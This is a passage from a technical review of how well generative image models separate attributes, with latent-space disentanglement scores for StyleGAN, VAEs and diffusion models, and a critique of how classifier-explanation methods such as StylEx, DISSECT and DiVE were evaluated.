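| β-VAE | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.30 |
| FactorVAE | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.30 |
| β-VAE with flexible clouds | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |

The drop on Shapes3D, from 0.53 to 0.18, is much larger than chance variation across ten seeds would produce. The 2018 comparison with tilted Gaussian clouds is a cleaner test of the mechanism, because a flow can bend the clouds as well as tilt them. The two results agree even though they used different scores.

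The same table also shows how much results can depend on the random seed. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 across runs with identical settings. Seven years after the original study, runs of this method could still range from nearly disentangled to thoroughly mixed. FactorVAE varied much less there, but ten seeds on one data set are weak evidence for preferring it, and on dSprites none of the methods averaged above 0.30.

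The April 2026 version of Allen's paper reports a similar comparison on dSprites, averaged over five runs. When the encoder's Gaussian posteriors had diagonal covariance, disentanglement and the orthogonality of the decoder's columns both broadly rose with β. When the posteriors had full covariance, neither showed a clear trend. Allen also tried lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training, on the theory that wide posteriors would first set the axes and narrow ones would then sharpen the images. The resulting models had both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. This would remove one practical objection to β-VAEs, that their images are blurry, but it doesn't show whether the axes are the right ones.

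Simon and colleagues argue that the same principle should apply to GANs and diffusion models, with an added penalty that keeps the effects of different coordinates orthogonal. Their image experiments used only VAEs, on dSprites and Shapes3D.

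## Measurements of generators trained on photographs

Photographs come without known factors, so researchers cannot score a face generator the way Locatello and colleagues scored models trained on dSprites. Instead, they usually run attribute classifiers on generated faces and treat the outputs as factor labels. Most such measurements concern StyleGAN, which computes several codes for each image, so researchers can compare latent spaces within one generator.

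### StyleGAN's latent spaces

StyleGAN2 starts from a list *z* of 512 independent draws from a bell curve, which is a point in the space Z. A mapping network of fully connected layers turns *z* into another list of 512 numbers, *w*, in the space W. Each image-generating layer then applies its own learned affine map (weighted sums plus constants) to *w* to produce style parameters *s*. Each parameter scales one channel, which is one of the grids of values that a layer processes in parallel. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) named the space of style parameters StyleSpace, or S. In a generator of 1024 × 1024 images, S has 9,088 dimensions, 3,040 of which affect only colour.

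The mapping network could reduce entanglement because W, unlike Z, doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution. Suppose again that hair length and beard thickness have a correlation of −0.5. The coordinates of Z are independent, so they can't be hair length and beard thickness. But the mapping network can set w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = −0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂, which have the right correlation. The rest of the generator can use w₁ for hair length and w₂ for beard thickness.

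Training does not force this outcome. One could multiply every *w* by any invertible matrix and adjust the affine maps to undo the multiplication, without changing any picture. The pictures therefore give no reason to prefer one set of axes in W.

This remixing leaves *s* unchanged, which is one reason to expect better disentanglement in S. The channels of S are also harder to mix with one another, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each channel separately. The architecture thus singles out the axes of S, much as axis-aligned noise singles out the axes of a VAE. Those axes may still not match attributes such as hair and beard, since a single channel could both widen the jaw and thicken the beard.

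### Scores for Z, W and S

Wu and colleagues sampled 500,000 latent codes from a StyleGAN2 already trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. They ran 40 classifiers, one for each CelebA attribute, on the generated faces and kept the 31 attributes that were present in more than 5% of faces and absent from more than 5%. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of faces with the highest classifier output and the 2% with the lowest, half to train the DCI probe and half to test it.

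In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurement on StyleGAN3, a version designed so that hair and skin texture move with the face. They scored one generator trained on centred, upright faces and another trained on faces in any position.

| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Equivalent number of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
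| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 10.7 |
| | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 4.9 |
| | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 8.7 |
| | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 6.2 |
| | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 9.0 |
| | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 6.6 |
| | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 2.1 |

The last column converts the disentanglement score into the number of attributes a coordinate would cover equally, assuming 31 attributes throughout. A coordinate whose importance falls equally on *n* of 31 attributes scores 1 − log *n* / log 31. A coordinate that is equally about lipstick and gender scores 0.80, more than the average for S in StyleGAN2. A score of 0.75 is what one would get from coordinates that each cover two or three attributes equally, so it does not indicate nearly clean control.

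Disentanglement and completeness increase from Z to W to S in all three generators. W is more entangled in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2, while S is less entangled. The informativeness of 0.99 applies only to clear cases, because the probe's data excluded the middle 96% of faces.

S may score higher than W partly because it is larger. With 9,088 coordinates instead of 512, a probe is more likely to find one that happens to line up with any given attribute. Wu and colleagues also compared S with W+, a space that feeds a different *w* to each of the generator's 18 layers and so has 9,216 dimensions. In that comparison, S scored 0.63 for disentanglement and W+ scored 0.54, a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.21 between S and W. But mixing codes across layers made the faces less natural, and only 25 attributes remained common enough to score. Alaluf and colleagues found the classifiers so unreliable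 on such faces that they gave no scores for W+, so the smaller gap is not solid evidence either.

### What single channels control

To find the channels behind an attribute, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 faces that a classifier rated strongly positive and ranked the channels by how far, and how consistently, their values departed from the average. They then judged the top 30 by eye. They set aside 14 of the 40 attributes as too rare, too subjective or too ordinary. Of the other 26, they found that 16 had at least one channel that seemed to change nothing else, among them smiling, glasses, grey hair, lipstick and gender. (The 16 include earrings, although their own list of channels marks the earring channel as entangled with gender.)

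The ten failures include "young", "chubby", "big lips" and "high cheekbones". Wu and colleagues suggest that these correlate with other visible attributes in FFHQ, as high cheekbones do with smiling. When they searched by image region, they found channels for two of the ten, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows.

That second search found 1,871 channels that acted mainly on one region of the face, about 31% of the channels that do more than set colour. The proportion was lower for generators of cars (15%) and bedrooms (8%). In the face generator, separate channels controlled how much of the ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring.

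In StyleSpace, wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own channel, but age does not. Someone who uses StyleSpace to explain a classifier can therefore report the effect of wrinkles or of grey hair, but to report an effect of age they must decide which channels together count as "age".

Changing one channel alone also has a drawback. All 9,088 style parameters are computed from the 512 numbers in *w* by affine maps, so the codes that occur in training lie on a flat 512-dimensional slice of S. Changing a single channel nearly always produces a code outside that slice. This may be why a single channel can add lipstick without the attributes that usually accompany it, but the generator was not trained on such codes, and a classifier may react to small unnatural details in the resulting images.

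Wu and colleagues found a related problem with real photographs. Searching S directly for codes that reproduced a photograph gave the closest reconstructions of any space, but edits to those codes produced visible artefacts. Codes found in W gave the poorest reconstructions and the most natural edits. This trade-off also matters for the explanation method StylEx, which takes its directions from S.

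### Attribute Dependency

DCI scores test whether a coordinate predicts an attribute. An explanation depends on what happens when someone moves the coordinate, and Wu and colleagues proposed Attribute Dependency to measure that. The logit lᵢ is the classifier's output for attribute *i* before conversion to a probability, and σ(lᵢ) is its standard deviation over generated faces.

1. Choose a target attribute *t* and take 3,000 faces that show little of it.
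2. Move each face along the direction until l_t has changed by a fixed fraction of σ(l_t), between a quarter and one.
3. For every other attribute, record the change in lᵢ divided by σ(lᵢ).

The mean version averages these changes over the other attributes, and the maximum version keeps only the largest for each face. Fixing the change in the target makes the comparison fair, because a direction with almost no effect would otherwise appear disentangled. Wu and colleagues also regenerated faces from unchanged codes with new random fine detail, to see how much that detail alone changes the logits.

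The StyleSpace paper compared its channels with two earlier methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN (Shen and colleagues), on gender, grey hair and lipstick. The StyleSpace channels had the lowest mean dependency for all three attributes at every strength, and lower maximum dependency as well. The edited images showed the same pattern, with InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction adding wrinkles and GANSpace's lipstick direction changing the lightness of the face.

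The mean dependency can be low even when a direction has a serious side effect. A direction that increases the glasses attribute by 0.9 standard deviations and leaves the other 29 attributes unchanged has a mean dependency of only 0.03. The maximum is the better guide for explaining a classifier, since one unnoticed attribute is enough to produce a false attribution. The choice of attributes also favoured StyleSpace. Wu and colleagues used three attributes for which every method had a direction, all of them among the 16 with a clean channel, and did not test age or cheekbones.

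### Directions fitted from labels

InterFaceGAN finds a direction much as Denton and colleagues did, using a linear support vector machine, which picks the boundary that separates the two groups of codes by the widest margin. Wu and colleagues say that InterFaceGAN needs more than 10,000 examples of each kind, while their own search can work with 10 to 30 positive examples.

Shen and colleagues compared the cosines between their directions, such as 0.49 between age and gender, with the correlations between the attribute scores of 500,000 generated faces, and the two agreed closely. This is expected in a space of independent bell-curve draws, because if two scores are weighted sums of the code, their correlation over random faces equals the cosine between their directions. Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the training photographs, in which old men are more likely to wear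 glasses.

Their remedy, conditional manipulation, subtracts from one direction its projection onto another. For directions n₁ and n₂ of length one, the new direction is

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂.

If n₁ is age and n₂ is gender, the result has a length of 0.87 and no overlap with gender. After it is rescaled to length one, its overlap with glasses also falls, from 0.38 to 0.14, because part of the overlap between age and glasses came from the overlap of both with gender. Subtraction can also create overlaps, so attributes other than the subtracted one need checking too. For example, an attribute with a cosine of 0 with age and 0.5 with gender would have a cosine of −0.28 with the new age direction.

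Shen and colleagues found that W gave better results than Z when they moved a face a long way along the age direction, and that projection could correct much of the problem in Z. In W, ageing a face also added glasses, and projection could not prevent this because the age and glasses directions were already almost perpendicular.

Perpendicular directions separate attributes only to the extent that attribute scores are weighted sums of the code's coordinates. Suppose that w₁ is age, w₃ is maleness, and the score for glasses is w₂ + 0.5w₁w₃, so that ageing raises the glasses score in men and lowers it in women. Over a balanced set of faces, these effects cancel. The normal to the best flat boundary for glasses is then perpendicular to the age direction, so there is nothing to subtract. But increasing w₁ by 1 still adds 0.5 to the glasses score of a man with w₃ = 1. A classifier that responds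 to glasses would therefore seem to respond to age, in opposite directions for men and women.

*Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (Shukor, Yao and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that real attributes depart from weighted sums. Shukor, Yao and colleagues encoded labelled celebrity photographs into W+ and trained a linear classifier for each of 40 attributes. Accuracy averaged 83% but was only 64% for the worst attribute. They then used the labels to train an invertible network that maps W+ nonlinearly to a new space. Average accuracy rose to 91%, disentanglement rose from 0.59 to 0.75, and completeness rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Making a face female in W+ also added makeup and lipstick, and this happened less in one version of the new space. These improvements apply to the labelled attributes, and there is no reason to expect them to extend to others.

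Curved paths don't solve the problem by themselves. When Alaluf and colleagues learned nonlinear edits in the W+ space of StyleGAN3, making a face angry still tended to change the background.

### Directions found without labels

GANSpace applies principal component analysis to many codes sampled from W, which gives 512 directions ordered by variance. A person then has to look at images generated along each direction, decide which of the generator's layers to apply it to, and name it. Vali and Bäckström (2024) point out in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* that only about the first 100 directions produce a noticeable change.

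Rescaling some directions in W, and adjusting the affine maps to undo it, would leave every picture unchanged but change which directions vary most. Variance in W is therefore not a property of faces, and there is only weak reason to expect a search based on it to find their factors.

Vali and Bäckström tested some of the resulting names. They moved 1,000 codes along each named direction in small steps, making 41 pictures per code, and correlated the step number with seven attributes that other networks estimated from the pictures. They then rescaled each direction's correlations to add up to 1. For GANSpace's "smile" direction, the rescaled correlation was 0.53 with age, 0.36 with race and only 0.005 with smiling. For the "age" direction from SeFa, another unsupervised method, it was 0.48 with gender and 0.25 with age. Vali and Bäckström's own directions matched their names better, but even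 for their "age" direction it was 0.37 with age and 0.24 with head tilt.

People named the "smile" direction by looking at faces, but the networks that scored it barely detected a smile. Either the name or the measurement is badly wrong, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

### Classifiers as judges of entanglement

Attribute classifiers learn from photographs in which attributes are correlated, so they may confuse the attributes whose separation they are supposed to measure. Wu and colleagues say that their lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man, and that their grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman.

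They responded by ignoring each logit's sign and using only how much it changes. That helps if the confusion adds a constant for each face, but not if the direction changes the confusing attribute. Suppose the lipstick logit equals lipstick + 0.5 × femaleness. A perfect gender direction, which raises femaleness by 1 and leaves lipstick unchanged, would change the logit by 0.5 and look entangled. A flawed direction that also removed 0.5 units of lipstick would leave the logit unchanged and look disentangled.

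Errors of this kind can therefore make a space look either better or worse than it is. They are a particular problem when the classifier being explained was trained on the same photographs as the attribute classifiers. Both may then treat femaleness as lipstick, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Wu and colleagues also used the same classifiers to choose the example faces for their channels and to score the results, although they checked the channels by eye in between.

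Keeping only the most extreme 2% of faces may make the problem worse for DCI. If the classifier's lipstick score partly reflects how female a face looks, the faces it scores highest will mostly be conspicuously female faces with lipstick, so the two attributes will be more strongly correlated in the kept faces than in the generated faces as a whole.

Some of the 31 attributes also overlap by definition, such as "no beard", "five-o'clock shadow", "goatee" and "sideburns". A channel that controlled only facial hair could be equally informative about all four, and would then score only 0.60 for disentanglement. Even an ideal code might score well below 1 on this list, so the equivalent numbers of attributes in the table probably overstate the entanglement a viewer would notice.

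Factors missing from the attribute list have the opposite effect on the score, because DCI ignores unlabelled factors. Wu and colleagues dropped nine attributes, including moustaches, baldness and necklaces, because too few or too many generated faces had them, and no CelebA attribute describes the direction of the light. Even a listed attribute may have little effect on the score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves that if a code omits some independent factors but captures the rest perfectly, its disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the sample grows, and only its informativeness falls. Human ratings would avoid the classifiers' confusions, but raters also work from a list of attributes.

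### Diffusion models

With diffusion models, it is also harder to decide what to score. In October 2026, *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues) compared ten existing methods on photographs, but gave no DCI score to Asyrp, which edits the h-space of a diffusion model and has no fixed latent code. The diffusion models that were scored have an extra component that supplies one. The table gives the range of disentanglement scores for each type.

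| | Human faces (FFHQ) | Animal faces | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAEs | 0.28–0.36 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.31–0.40 |
| GAN-based methods | 0.36–0.60 | 0.31–0.57 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Diffusion-based methods | 0.48–0.61 | 0.43–0.53 | 0.42–0.60 |
| GeoNaviDiff | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

*GeoNaviDiff* combines a GAN with a diffusion model. Sun and colleagues change one StyleSpace channel in a StyleGAN2, compare the pictures' h-space values before and after, and train a network to make the corresponding change in a diffusion model. The diffusion model provides the image quality, and the GAN provides the separation of attributes.

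These scores aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because Sun and colleagues defined their own factors for each collection. One of their GAN entries, the W+ encoder e4e, scored 0.36 on faces. Wu and colleagues had obtained 0.54 for W+, and Shukor and colleagues 0.59. All three scores are for StyleGAN2 codes, but the teams obtained the codes and labelled the attributes in different ways. The resulting spread of 0.23 is larger than the gap Wu and colleagues measured between W and S.

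*LatentGandr* (2026) describes the latent directions of diffusion models as less closely aligned with meaningful attributes than those of GANs. The table shows no such gap, but most of its diffusion entries are models built for disentanglement, so the latent directions of ordinary diffusion models may still be less closely aligned than those of GANs.

In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion, an ordinary text-to-image model, with 1,000 nouns that people had rated on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous or has corners. They trained linear probes to predict the ratings from three places in the model: the text encoder (CLIP), the network's narrowest layer (the h-space), and the network's output. They called two attributes entangled in the model if their probes had significantly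 similar or opposite weights, and entangled for people if their ratings were significantly similar or opposite.

| | Entangled in the model only | Entangled for people only |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% |
| Narrowest layer | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Output | 20.2% | 4.0% |

Braunstein and colleagues conclude that attributes become harder to tell apart as the model turns the prompt into a picture. Their test may explain part of this trend. Their probes used about 120 weights for the text encoder, but they searched between 600 and 1,100 for the narrowest layer and between 1,550 and 1,950 for the output. With more weights, a weaker resemblance between probes counts as significant, so a cosine of 0.1 would be attributed to chance with 120 weights but count as entanglement with 1,550. They also did not alter the model's representations, so the percentages describe how the model represents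 objects, not what moving along a latent direction would do to a face.

Papers on editing faces with diffusion models keep reporting side effects. *CompSlider* (2025) describes age controls that also change the smile, and attributes this to some combinations of attributes being more common than others in the training data. To correct this, it adds randomly chosen combinations during training. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that directions taken straight from the text embedding are less pure than those from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the embedding as a longer list of mostly zeros. *AttDiff-GAN* (April 2026) replaces directions with a separate editing network, arguing that directions for different attributes are often not orthogonal and that changing a face's age also changed unrelated content.

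These papers judge success in different ways. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) infers that its edits are approximately disentangled because the person remains recognisable. This is weak evidence, since a person can gain glasses and grey hair and still be recognisable. *CASL* (2026) weighs the change in the target attribute against unintended changes, which is closer to what an explanation needs. It reports its largest gains on attributes such as "young", which tends to occur with smooth skin.

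### Has entanglement shrunk?

DCI disentanglement scores have improved for people who change the coordinates they use. Moving from Z to S within StyleGAN2 reduces the equivalent number of attributes per coordinate from about eleven to between two and three, and S improved again in StyleGAN3. W got worse between the same two versions, so a newer generator alone does not explain the improvement. On Attribute Dependency, S does better than earlier ways of choosing directions for three attributes of one generator, but there is no trend over time.

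Diffusion models have no series of scores measured under one protocol, so any trend is unknown. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the best existing diffusion method scored 0.61 on human faces and the best existing GAN method scored 0.60. The method that beat both in October 2026 took its controls from the style channels of StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020.

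## Explanation methods built on latent directions and how they were evaluated

StylEx takes its directions from StyleGAN2's style channels, which score better for disentanglement than the generator's other latent spaces. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) argued in *Explaining in Style* that disentangled channels are not enough, because an ordinary generator may never learn to produce the details that a particular classifier uses. They therefore used the classifier in training a StyleGAN2, then searched its style channels for the ones that changed the classifier's output most.

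### How StylEx works

During training, StylEx makes a copy of each photograph *x*:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a code *w*.
2. StylEx appends the classifier's output for the photograph, *C*(*x*), to the code.
3. Learned affine maps turn the extended code into style parameters, and the generator makes the copy *x*′ from them.

Training against a discriminator makes the copies look more like real photographs. A reconstruction loss penalises differences between copy and original in pixels, perceptual features and encoder codes. A classifier loss penalises any difference between *C*(*x*′) and *C*(*x*), so if the classifier labels an eye "diseased" but its copy "healthy", the copy is penalised even if it looks right.

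A search called AttFind then picks the channels. For a target class such as "old", it starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class.

1. It raises and lowers every style coordinate in every image, and records how much the classifier's logit for "old" changes.
2. It averages the changes over the images, and discards a coordinate if raising and lowering it both increase the average.
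3. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. It removes the images in which this one change raised the logit by more than a set threshold, and starts again with the rest.

The search ends when it has found a chosen number of attributes or has no images left. Removing images helps it find attributes that affect the classifier's score for only some faces. Suppose glasses raise the "old" score for most faces and grey hair raises it for the rest. The average effect of grey hair over all faces may be small, but it grows once the faces affected by glasses are removed.

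To explain one image, StylEx ranks the chosen attributes by their effect on that image, or adds them one after another until the classifier changes its decision. A person looks at the pictures and names the changes.

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, used a simpler search on handwritten digits. They ranked style channels by the gradient of the classifier's score for the correct digit, and judged by eye that some of the top ten added noise while others bent the digit or hid part of it. They relied on earlier work to claim that the channels are disentangled. That was risky because every corrupted digit in their training set had both noise and blur, so a channel that appears to add noise could easily add blur too.

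### What the flip rates show

Lang and colleagues changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that use an ordinary StyleGAN2. One still picks channels with AttFind, and the other uses Wu and colleagues' method, which picks the channels whose values differ most between the classes.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary generator | Wu and colleagues' selection |
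|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement came from the search, and training with the classifier added less than one percentage point. On retinas, the improvement depended entirely on that training. Lang and colleagues found that the retinal generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, so no search could have found a direction that added the disease. The classifier loss is a good remedy for this problem of omission.

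A flip shows that the changes together influence the classifier, but not whether each coordinate changes one attribute. The two portrait generators illustrate this. Hair length (z₁) and beard thickness (z₂) again follow standard bell curves. For portraits with a negative score, each coordinate moves one step in whichever direction raises the score. The table gives the share of these portraits whose score becomes positive.

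| Classifier's score | Flipped with *G* | Flipped with *G*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2z₁ | 68% | 84% |
| 3z₁ + 4z₂ | 84% | 68% |

For the classifier that uses only hair, the steps in *G* raise the score by 2. The entangled steps in *G*′ raise it by 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 because both axes affect the hair, so they flip more portraits. For the classifier that uses both factors, the steps in *G* add 3 + 4 = 7, while one axis of *G*′ has no effect and the other adds 5. Without knowing the classifier, we can't tell from the flip rate which generator is disentangled.

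Searching for the largest effect can also favour channels that mix factors. With the score 3z₁ + 4z₂, the best single coordinate of *G* changes the score by 4, and the best coordinate of *G*′ changes it by 5. If one generator had both kinds of channel, AttFind would pick the mixed one first. StyleGAN2 has thousands of channels, so even if most of them each controlled a single factor, the ones with the largest effects might still mix several.

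### What users recognised

Lang and colleagues also ran a two-part user study. In one part, people saw four animations, each showing an image as one attribute changed. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing, and people had to pick which of the two on the right also showed it, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
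| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |

These results rule out coordinates that change different features in different images. Lang and colleagues give the example of a coordinate that dilates the pupils of some cats and shortens the ears of others. A name based on a few pictures would not reliably fit the next one. High accuracy also means that the attributes differ visibly from one another.

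But the axes of *G*′ would pass this test easily, because their effects are consistent and easy to tell apart. One always lengthens the hair and the other always shortens it, and both always thin the beard. A side effect that appears every time may even help, because it gives people a second clue.

How easily people recognise a channel also doesn't show how much it influences the classifier. On the leaf images, people recognised the channels selected by the older method almost as often as those selected by StylEx, but changing the older method's channels flipped only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions.

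In the other part of the study, different people watched one attribute change in four animations and described it in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. The descriptions all shared a word for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of the attributes from the older method.

This is good evidence that people agree on names. However, participants had to describe only the single most prominent change, so someone who saw both glasses and deeper wrinkles would still have written "glasses". Asking them to list everything that changed would have tested entanglement more directly, at little extra cost.

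### Does training with the classifier separate attributes?

StylEx has a reasonable defence against the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns unlabelled images and StylEx also has the classifier's output for every image. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, make this argument explicitly for their own method, describing the classifier's probabilities and gradients as a new form of weak supervision. Perhaps this supplies the inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary.

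The classifier loss alone can't play that role. If *G* and *G*′ both copy every portrait perfectly, the classifier gives each copy the same output as its original, so the loss is zero for both.

The classifier's output might still help as a side variable, like the decade a portrait was taken. The theorems about side variables require the factors to be independent among images with the same value of that variable. A classifier's output tends to break this condition for the factors it combines. Among portraits with the same value of 3z₁ + 4z₂, those with longer hair must have thinner beards, so hair and beard are perfectly dependent even if they are independent across all portraits.

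Rewarding latent directions for their influence on a classifier can merge separate factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed a classifier that gives a positive answer only when two conditions hold, as if it accepted only portraits with both long hair and a thick beard. Their training objective has one term for influence on the classifier and another for matching the data distribution. They found that the influence term pulls both latent directions towards the same diagonal, along which both conditions become true together. The data term pulls the directions apart, because two nearly parallel directions can't reproduce a round cloud of data. If the data term's weight is too low, both directions become nearly the same mixture of the two factors.

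StylEx has no explicit influence reward of this kind, and its results give some evidence against wholesale merging. Changing ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the cat and dog images, and Lang and colleagues needed 40 to flip 94%. If training had packed every difference between cats and dogs into one channel, changing that channel alone would have flipped most images. Similarly, one sick leaf needed three separate changes before the classifier labeled it healthy. So the class difference is spread over many channels, though each channel could still mix two or three attributes.

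Any separation StylEx achieves probably comes from the architecture of StyleGAN2, whose channels were already fairly well separated without a classifier. The reported comparisons don't show whether training with the classifier improved or damaged that separation, because Lang and colleagues removed this training only when measuring flip rates. In the user study, the alternative differed from StylEx in both its training and its channel selection method. The defence works for relevance, since training with the classifier makes the generator draw what the classifier uses, but it is unproven for separation.

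### Other ways of seeking separate attributes

DISSECT and DiVE (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021, *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*) both make separation part of the training objective, but in different ways. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had a different goal.

| Method | What is meant to separate the attributes | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
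| DISSECT | A network that must recognise which control changed the image | Influence, realism, and whether a new network can tell the controls apart |
| DiVE | A β-TCVAE, with changes to few coordinates and in perpendicular directions | Flips, realism, and how many attributes changed |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Independent coordinates, divided into relevant and irrelevant groups | Influence of each coordinate on the classifier |

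The generator in DISSECT has several controls. Given an image, a control and a target output, it redraws the image so that the classifier gives that output. A second network, the disentangler, takes the images before and after and predicts which control made the change. Training rewards the generator when the prediction is correct, which penalizes controls that make the same change.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the result by training a new network to make the same guess. Its accuracy was 95.0% on CelebA and 100% on Shapes3D, compared with 18.7% and 45.3% for an earlier method that they had extended to several controls but without a disentangler. These results show that the training worked as designed, but not that each control changes one attribute, since the two axes of *G*′ would again score perfectly.

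Their experiments with deliberately chosen classifiers are more informative because the right answers were known. One classifier accepted a Shapes3D image if the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT found one control for each colour, whereas both controls of the extended older method changed the same colour. Another classifier detected smiles and was trained on CelebA photographs in which only people with blond hair or bangs smiled. One control mainly made the hair blond, and the other added bangs without changing the hair colour. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues judged whether the controls matched the right answers by looking at the pictures.

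The Shapes3D experiment also exposed a conflict between disentangling the controls and requiring each one to be able to produce any classifier output by itself. If an image has both a red object and a cyan floor, the classifier will reject it only when both colours change, so every successful control must change both. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mention in a footnote that the controls then change different combinations of colours. No amount of disentanglement would solve this, because the classifier's rule requires a joint change.

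In DiVE, Rodríguez and colleagues accept Locatello and colleagues' result that the factors can't be identified in general, and rely instead on the inductive bias of the β-TCVAE, one of the methods in the 12,000-model study. After training it, they search for several changes to each image's latent code. Each change must alter the classifier's output, keep the image similar to the original and be perpendicular to the other changes. A penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates favors changing only a few of them.

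That last penalty helps if the coordinates are disentangled, but can do harm if they aren't. Suppose we ignore the penalty on the picture and want to raise the score 2z₁ by 2 in the latent space of *G*′.

| Change to the code | Sum of absolute changes | Change in hair | Change in beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25, 0) | 1.25 | +1 | −0.75 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.40 | +1 | 0 |

The penalty favours the first row, which uses a single coordinate but thins the beard unnecessarily. Straight-line distance would favour the second row, which changes only the hair, because its length is 1 instead of 1.25.

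To evaluate DiVE, Rodríguez and colleagues counted how many of CelebA's attributes changed when an edit flipped a classifier's prediction of whether a face was young. They detected the changes with a separate network trained on a larger collection of faces. The best version of DiVE changed 4.6 attributes on average, compared with 6.9 for xGEM+, an earlier VAE-based method. With a β-TCVAE, xGEM+ still changed 6.7, so most of DiVE's advantage seems to come from how it searches, and little from its more disentangled latent code.

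A low count of changed attributes doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Progressive Exaggeration, another earlier method, changed only 3.7 attributes, but about 95% of its explanations were trivial, meaning they changed the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. A user also can't tell from a count of 4.6 which of the changes moved the score.

A second test in the same paper directly measures one unintended change. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on data in which gender and smiling were unrelated, and estimated how strongly it relied on gender. They then counted how many counterfactual images changed the person's gender. They repeated this with a classifier trained on data in which only men smiled.

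| Classifier and target | Estimated reliance on gender | Gender changed by DiVE | By Progressive Exaggeration | By xGEM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, smiling | 4% | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Unbiased, not smiling | 0% | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| Biased, smiling | 75% | 22% | 12% | 29% |
| Biased, not smiling | 67% | 36% | 35% | 33% |

All three methods changed gender too often when it didn't matter and too seldom when it did. Someone using DiVE could still have told the two classifiers apart, but would have greatly underestimated the bias. The estimates came from a network that recognised gender perfectly on the data, so this measurement is more trustworthy than most, although it covers only one attribute.

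The generative causal explanations of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aim only to separate the latent coordinates a classifier uses from those it ignores. To test this separation on a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, they measured the mutual information between each coordinate and the classifier's output. They also replaced one coordinate at a time with a random value and recorded the loss of accuracy. The coordinates meant to matter had large effects, and the others had almost none.

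These tests fit the goal, but they don't show what each coordinate looks like to a person. One influential coordinate was enough to describe classifiers of the digits 3 and 8, and changing it closed or opened the loops that distinguish the two. A face classifier that uses hair, makeup and jaw shape would be much harder to describe with one coordinate.

Labelled attributes do not necessarily remove the difficulty. Alipour and colleagues, whose network edits faces by labelled attribute, summarised the effects with two flip rates for each attribute. The necessity score is the probability that changing the attribute turns a positive decision negative, and the sufficiency score is the probability that changing it turns a negative decision positive.

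The training loss covers only the attributes a user asks to set and the distance between the old and new codes. When a user asks for a moustache, only the distance term penalizes making the face more male as well. Alipour and colleagues admit that their method doesn't separate the attributes' effects well, and they propose learning a causal model of how the attributes influence one another. Such a model would at least make clear which side effects belong to the attribute.

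### Diffusion and flow methods from 2025 and 2026

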